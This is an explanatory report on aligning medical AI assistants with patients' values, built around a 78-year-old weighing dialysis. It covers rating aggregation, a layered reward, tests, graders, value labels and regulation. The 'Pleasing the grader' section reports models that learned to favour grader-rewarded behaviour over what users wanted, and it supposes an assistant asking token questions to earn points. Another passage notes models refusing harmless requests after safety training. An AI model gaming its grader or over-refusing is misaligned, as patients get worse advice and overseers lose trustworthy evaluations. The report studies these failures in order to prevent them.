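Majority voting may cost more than fairness. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity. People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining them in different ways, and measured how far toxicity fell:

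| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them, kept separate | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging the ratings did almost as well, so much of the benefit seems to come from keeping the strength of minority ratings, which a majority vote discards. The amount of data probably matters too, since requiring all raters to agree eliminated most of the answers.

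The study's findings apply only partly to medicine. The questions concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, agreeing with human experts 85% of the time. More importantly, nearly everyone wants less toxicity, so the researchers could say which model did better. There is no similar agreement on whether more or fewer patients should choose dialysis. Keeping all the ratings still produced one model with one way of answering. The study is a good reason to store every judgment with its strength, particularly judgments about safety or respect, but it isn't evidence that a model trained this way would give the 78-year-old advice that fits her.

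### Pleasing the grader

A model can learn to satisfy the grader instead of the patient, even when the criteria are well chosen. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader rewarded.

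In a medical assistant, this could be a token question. If the rubric gives 4 points for asking what matters to the patient, the assistant can earn them by asking and then ignore her answer. Adding more criteria won't reliably prevent this, because the assistant can satisfy those superficially too. It would be safer to make a large part of the reward depend on whether the final recommendation suits her.

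### A layered reward for the 78-year-old

Developers can combine these methods so that each covers the part of the advice it suits, and only the ranking of options depends on the patient's values. One simple version is

R = −20 × violations + 2 × disclosure + 2 × elicitation + fit.

A violation is a false claim that matters to the decision, or a recommendation outside the acceptable range. Disclosure is 1 if the answer describes the other acceptable options, and elicitation is 1 if it asks about the patient's values or checks them. Otherwise, each is 0. Fit is how much better the recommended option is than her worst acceptable option, measured in months at home according to her own trade-off and capped at 10. Fit is 0 if the answer makes no recommendation.

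In the earlier example, the patient would live 20 months on conservative care or 25 on dialysis. Conservative care is better by 5 months if she values a month on dialysis at 0.6 of a month at home, but dialysis is better by 2.5 months if she values it at 0.9. This calculation omits the three-month trial for simplicity.

| Answer | Total if a dialysis month is worth 0.6 | Total if it is worth 0.9 |
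|---|---|---|
| Encourages dialysis, mentions no alternative (A) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Describes both options and asks what she wants (B) | 4 | 4 |
| Describes both, checks her values, recommends conservative care | 9 | 4 |
| Describes both, checks her values, recommends dialysis | 4 | 6.5 |
| Recommends conservative care as above, but adds that dialysis never lengthens life | −11 | −16 |
| Describes both, checks her values, recommends the herbal cleanse | −16 | −16 |

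The best recommendation changes with her values, as it should. The false claim and the cleanse lose in both columns and always would, because the other layers can add at most 14 points. Answer B is a good first reply, but once she has said what she wants, a recommendation based on her wishes scores higher. Developers could also check the reward by changing one detail at a time. If they change her age but not her prognosis or values, the scores should stay the same.

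To discourage questions asked only for show, developers could wait until the end of a conversation to score how well the advice fits the patient. They could write simulated patients with known trade-offs and hide those trade-offs from the assistant, so that it has to ask about them. A good question would raise the fit score by improving the advice, as in the earlier calculation of what asking is worth, while a question whose answer the assistant ignores would add nothing to that score. Disclosing alternatives should still earn separate points, because patients are entitled to hear about them even if they don't change the recommendation.

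The score should also reflect uncertainty about her values. If 80% of answers are correct and she says she minds dialysis a lot, there is a 73% chance that she does. Dialysis is then worth about 17 months on average, and the advantage of conservative care shrinks from 5 months to 3. This makes checking her answer relatively more valuable.

Comparisons between people still matter here, though less than in a pooled reward, because a patient with larger gains and losses could influence training more than others. Some training methods, including the one Lyu and colleagues used, reduce this effect by standardising the scores of several answers to the same question.

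The heavy penalty is the riskiest part of the reward. Lyu and colleagues' grader model agreed with the reference grader on 87.6% of criteria. If the grader sometimes mistakes a correct survival figure for a false claim, the assistant may learn to leave out figures. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports a related trade-off. Safety training improved the detection of harmful requests by up to 42%, but models differed in how often they then refused harmless ones. A second check should confirm any violation before the penalty applies. Where experts disagree about the evidence or the limits of the range, the reward should not penalize either position.

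The numbers 20, 2 and 2 are value judgments too, but they are visible, and a panel of patients and clinicians could argue about them. Reducing her values to one exchange rate is harder to defend because it leaves out her worry about being a burden, which may matter more to her than any number of months. For concerns like that, a conversational reward could judge the fit from her own words, though the error rates that Blair, Larson and Law found are a reason to be cautious about trusting it.

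The calculations show only that the design behaves sensibly on invented patients. No trial appears to have compared outcomes for real patients under pooled, conditional and layered rewards.

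## Testing the assistant and overseeing it in use

The layered reward ranks answers sensibly in theory, but an assistant trained on it could still learn to recommend dialysis whatever the 78-year-old says she wants. Developers need tests that can detect this before patients use the assistant, and hospitals need ways to notice if its advice changes later.

### Six tests in order

Tests 1 to 4 use written cases, while tests 5 and 6 need patients. If an assistant fails a test, developers should fix the assistant before running the next test.

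| Test | What testers do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Factual safety | Ask about survival, drugs and emergencies | A false claim that could change a decision, or no advice to call an ambulance when she needs one |
| 2. Coverage | Ask about treatment in many ways, including questions that mention only one option | The answer leaves out an acceptable option or offers the herbal cleanse as a treatment |
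| 3. Changed values | Change only what the patient says she values | The recommendation stays the same when her values favour another option |
| 4. Unchanged values | Change only her tone, or personal details that don't affect her prognosis | The recommendation changes more often than it does when the text stays the same |
| 5. Later choice | Hide the recommendation from her and compare it with what she chooses | It matches no more often than the most common choice would |
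| 6. Trial | Assign patients at random to the assistant or usual care | Choices fit patients' values no better, or regret rises |

Test 1 can turn up no dangerous errors even when the assistant makes them often enough to affect many patients. If dangerous errors occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so 300 conversations without an error are still compatible with a rate of 1%, or 10,000 errors if a million patients each had one conversation. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 conversations without an error.

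Test 2 should include narrow questions, because a woman who asks how to prepare for dialysis may not know that conservative care exists. An answer that names conservative care only to dismiss it should also fail.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, piloted a version of test 3. Four models received two cases based on the notes of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Each case ended with a statement of what the patient wanted, such as quality of life over length. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5. They acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. Basu had predicted the direction of the shift for eight of the statements. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved as predicted on all eight, GPT-5.2's and Claude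 4.5 Sonnet's on six each, and Gemini 3 Pro's on five.

Two cases are too few to rank the models, and a model can change its rating without changing the treatment it recommends. A larger shift isn't always better, since some wishes shouldn't change the recommendation. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering made it slightly less responsive, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

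Testers can set an exact target by using cases where they know the value at which the recommendation should change. In the earlier example, dialysis was the better choice only if the woman valued a month on it at more than 0.8 of a month at home. Testers could present her case with values of 0.6, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the recommendation should switch between 0.75 and 0.85. If it switches between 0.6 and 0.75, the assistant is giving extra months more weight than she does.

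For test 4, the aneurysm study has already shown that changing the narrator can alter the advice. Basu also cites Omar and colleagues, who found across 1.7 million model outputs that certain labels for race, housing or sexual orientation systematically changed recommendations. Testers should look at the direction of such changes as well as their number. Suppose 20 of 200 recommendations change when the case describes the patient as poor. If 10 move towards dialysis and 10 away from it, the assistant is unstable. If 18 of the 20 move away, it is probably biased, because chance would produce a split that uneven only about 4 times in 10,000.

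Tests 3 and 4 have to be used together, because an assistant that recommends dialysis to everyone would pass test 4, and one that reacts to every change of wording might pass test 3.

In test 5, the assistant talks to the patient about her values and records a recommendation, but doesn't show it to her because it could influence her choice. She then decides with her nephrologist. Testers should interview each patient whose choice didn't match the recommendation, since the assistant may have misunderstood her or she may have given in to her daughter.

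Regret would be impractical as the main outcome of the trial in test 6. If regret scores have a standard deviation of 20, the trial would need about 4,400 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 1.2-point difference found with decision aids. A more practical main outcome would be whether patients make informed choices that match their values. If 30% of patients do so with usual care, and the assistant raises that share by 75%, as decision aids did, to about 53%, the trial would need only about 75 patients per group. Researchers should still record regret, in case it rises. They should also check whether more patients choose one treatment without their choices matching their values any better, which would suggest that the assistant is persuading them instead of helping them decide.

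### How many raters a split needs

Developers may also want to compare the assistant with a panel of people, and such panels are often small. ValuePrism's had 25 physicians. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n raters is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If 55% of 25 raters agree, the margin of error is 19.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 35.5% to 74.5%. A panel this small can't distinguish a case that divides the profession almost evenly from one on which 70% of doctors would agree. Even a split of 18 to 7 is compatible with agreement across the profession of anywhere from about 54% to 90%.

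| Aim | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 55% share to within 10 points | 96 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 381 |
| Tell a true 55% from a fixed 70%, with an 80% chance of success | 78 |
| Tell 55% in one group from 70% in another, with the same chance | 163 in each group |

The last row matters most for pluralistic alignment because it covers comparisons between groups, such as patients and nephrologists. The figures assume that raters answer independently. If researchers recruit 20 nephrologists from each hospital and colleagues' answers have a correlation of 0.05, the number of nephrologists needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 318.

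Adding cases makes averages across cases more precise, but it doesn't make the estimate for any single case more precise. With a thousand cases and 25 raters each, the estimate for an evenly split case would still be uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points either way.

### Checking automated graders

Clinicians can't read 30,000 conversations, so developers use language models as graders. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues tested how well this works in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (September 2026). They introduced GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by clinicians and AI models. Eight models graded the same answers using the published scoring rules. The table shows how often physicians agreed with each other, and how often the best of the three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5) agreed with them. Two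 scores agree if they are within one point on a five-point scale, or within 10% on the other tasks.

| Task | Between physicians | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Emergency diagnoses | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

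No model matched the physicians on every task. Gemini did well on diagnostic reasoning, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. Of the three, Claude graded the diagnostic puzzles most harshly and the emergency cases most leniently, so developers can't correct a grader by adding a fixed number of points. The largest gap was in management decisions, the task most like advising on dialysis, but that task had only five cases and the gap was smaller on a measure that allows for chance agreement.

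Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller open model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92% on the diagnostic puzzles and from 46% to 61% on diagnostic reasoning. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable and lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%.

A grader trained this way also learns its panel's preferences. If nephrologists supplied the scores, the grader would probably give higher scores to advice that puts the same weight on extra months of life as they do. Developers could use this by training one grader on patients' scores and another on nephrologists', then having people review the answers on which the two disagree.

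The study also suggests that scoring rules can reward generic answers. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points on four of five management questions after seeing at most the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of a case. Developers can check for this by deleting what the 78-year-old said about her values and having the assistant answer again. If its score barely falls, the scoring doesn't measure whether the advice fits her.

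### What an ethics benchmark rewards

*PrinciplismQA* shows how a benchmark can measure ethical discussion without measuring the decision. Its 2,182 multiple-choice questions come from textbooks, and each has one correct answer. Answers to its open questions get full, half or no credit for each key point that models extracted from expert commentaries in the AMA Journal of Ethics. In one example, *PrinciplismQA* treats both discharging and restraining a patient as clinically valid. The rubric gives credit for naming the conflict between principles, comparing the alternatives and agreeing with the expert consensus.

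OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the open questions, with 80.7 out of 100. Medical training helped on these questions, since MedGemma-27B scored 64.3 and the general model it was based on scored 40.1. But an assistant that discussed autonomy and beneficence well could earn most of the points for the 78-year-old's case while recommending the option she likes least.

The automated grader agreed with the average of three experts slightly more closely (0.71) than the experts agreed with one another (0.67). Averaging three people's scores removes some of their noise and makes the average easier to match, so this result doesn't show that the grader grades better than an expert.

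A single answer key works for facts and for firm limits, such as not starting dialysis against a patient's will. But using one to rank options treats one set of values as correct. Test writers could instead publish a list of acceptable options and a separate key for each stated set of values.

### Value labels

Tests are more useful if buyers can see the results. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), a paper in NEJM AI by Isaac Kohane and colleagues, proposes publishing them on a label called Values In the Model. The label would state, for example, whether a system tends towards aggressive or conservative treatment and how it weighs autonomy against preventing harm. It would also disclose whether the developer had deliberately aligned the system with a hospital's or an insurer's interests.

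The label would be based on a large library of short clinical cases in which values conflict. Patients, clinicians, insurers, ethicists and others would answer them, and the label would show how closely a system's choices matched each group's. In one case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses oral supplements. Asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% of clinicians put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. Matching the majority would mean very little when clinicians are so evenly divided, so the label should report the whole distribution.

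*The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to collect such data. One part would record what laypeople and professionals decide in many clinical situations, and what they think people ought to decide. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that the project aims to test models in places such as rural India and Chinese and American cities, and to see whether developers can adjust them to local values. This would help set a local acceptable range, but it would not reveal what a particular patient wants.

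Labels also go out of date and may not apply across specialties. In Basu's pilot, GPT-5.2's default recommendation scored 4 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. A label should carry a date and a model version, and give separate results for kidney care. The library needs new cases from time to time, because developers may train on the old ones.

A serious objection to labels is that they shift the burden to clinicians and patients. A nephrologist with a full clinic is unlikely to study a model's value profile, and the 78-year-old shouldn't have to. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, some participants who saw prototype labels expected their clinicians to explain them, which would take time in appointments. Labels also don't fix a badly weighted model.

 

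The objection holds for bedside use, but hospital committees that buy and monitor these systems have the time and expertise to read a label. The patient needs something simpler in the answer, such as a note that the recommendation depends on how much she minds spending time in hospital. Developers should also have to correct a weighting that fails test 3, whether or not they have disclosed it.

### Handing over to a person

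Even a well-tested assistant will meet situations it should not handle alone. The division of authority described earlier suggests when it should hand them over and to whom.

| Situation | Hand over to |
|---|---|
| Symptoms that may be an emergency | Ambulance service |
| The patient can't follow the conversation | A clinician who can assess her capacity |
| The assistant and her doctor disagree about a fact | The treating clinician |
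| Someone may be pressing her to accept or refuse treatment | A clinician or ethicist who can see her alone |
| Her daughter wants to override a written refusal, or the family and doctors can't agree | An ethics consultation |

A patient's single remark about being a burden shouldn't end the conversation. The assistant can ask her about it and hand the conversation over if her answer suggests pressure. With her permission, it should pass on a short summary in her own words so that she doesn't have to start again. Hospitals should test these rules by reviewing a random sample of conversations that the assistant did not hand over, since complaints alone would miss many failures.

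### Logs and value settings

For each recommendation, the log should record:

- the model version and any instructions that the hospital or vendor added
- what the patient said about her values, and any later correction
- the options the assistant described and the one it recommended
- any hand-over, and whether a clinician changed the advice and why.

These records can contain things she wouldn't tell her family, so access to them should be at least as restricted as access to her medical notes.

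The patient should be able to change her own values setting at any time, and a surrogate should be able to change it only when the law lets the surrogate decide. A hospital committee that includes patients and ethicists could approve changes to the local acceptable range and publish its reason for each. Sales and finance staff should have no access to either setting.

The hospital should also decide in advance what would make it switch the assistant off. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* treats the lack of such criteria as a sign that an organisation hasn't thought enough about patient safety. One criterion could be a shift in the switching point from test 3. The hospital can measure this by running the same hidden cases every week and after each update.

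### How commercial interests can enter

A company can change a model's advice without retraining it, by adding instructions that the user never sees. Harvard Magazine reports that in the earlier case of the 14-year-old boy, GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when answering as his specialist but gave a scientific rationale for denying it when answering as the insurer. Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in approvals across the system could redirect billions of dollars. Companies can also have an incentive to encourage treatment, since a dialysis company would earn more from an assistant that favoured dialysis.

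Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for older people, is piloting WISeR, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the vendors' pay depends partly on savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This doesn't prove that the payments caused the difference, but measuring the difference required records of both the AI's and the clinicians' decisions.

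In *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, Wachter (2026) points out that patients, clinicians, insurers and manufacturers wanted different things long before AI. Quoted in *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026), he warns that seeking the best care for every individual could bankrupt the system, while making cost-effectiveness the default would provoke talk of "AI death panels". He suggests that tools show clinicians several recommendations with the trade-offs of each. That would help, provided nobody with a financial interest chooses which recommendations appear. Hospitals should run tests 2 to 4 on the finished product, including its hidden instructions, because results for the underlying model may not apply to the product.

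### American and European rules in late 2026

The United States is relaxing its disclosure rules. Since January 2025, certified health-record software with predictive tools has had to give users 31 facts about each tool, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Developers have also had to manage the tools' risks. Nonalgorithmic reports that both duties end on 28 December 2026 under a new federal rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). ONC, the federal office responsible, argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care and that compliance discouraged investment.

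The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal. Most public comments opposed removing them, and some pointed out that the cards' main readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but small hospitals may have little bargaining power. In any case, the cards did not report value profiles or cover chatbots that patients use at home.

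The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices. A 2016 law exempts certain decision-support software for health professionals if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients, although the FDA leaves much general health information unregulated. In 2026, the agency was still seeking comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Federal nondiscrimination rules also require health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination by decision-support tools, including age discrimination. Test 4 would provide evidence of that.

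Some states add their own requirements. California, for example, requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and to explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. It also bars health insurers from leaving decisions about medical necessity to AI alone.

In the European Union, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and an outside body generally has to assess software that informs treatment decisions. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that need such an assessment as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, keep automatic logs, explain the systems' limits and design them so that people can oversee them. These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for medical devices, and the European Commission proposed in November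 2025 to postpone it to August 2028. Since August 2026, developers have had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI.

In both the US and Europe, whether the medical device rules cover an assistant depends largely on its maker's stated purpose. So a general chatbot may fall outside the rules even if a 78-year-old patient relies on it to decide about dialysis. None of these rules specifically requires a developer to show that a recommendation changes when the patient's values do.
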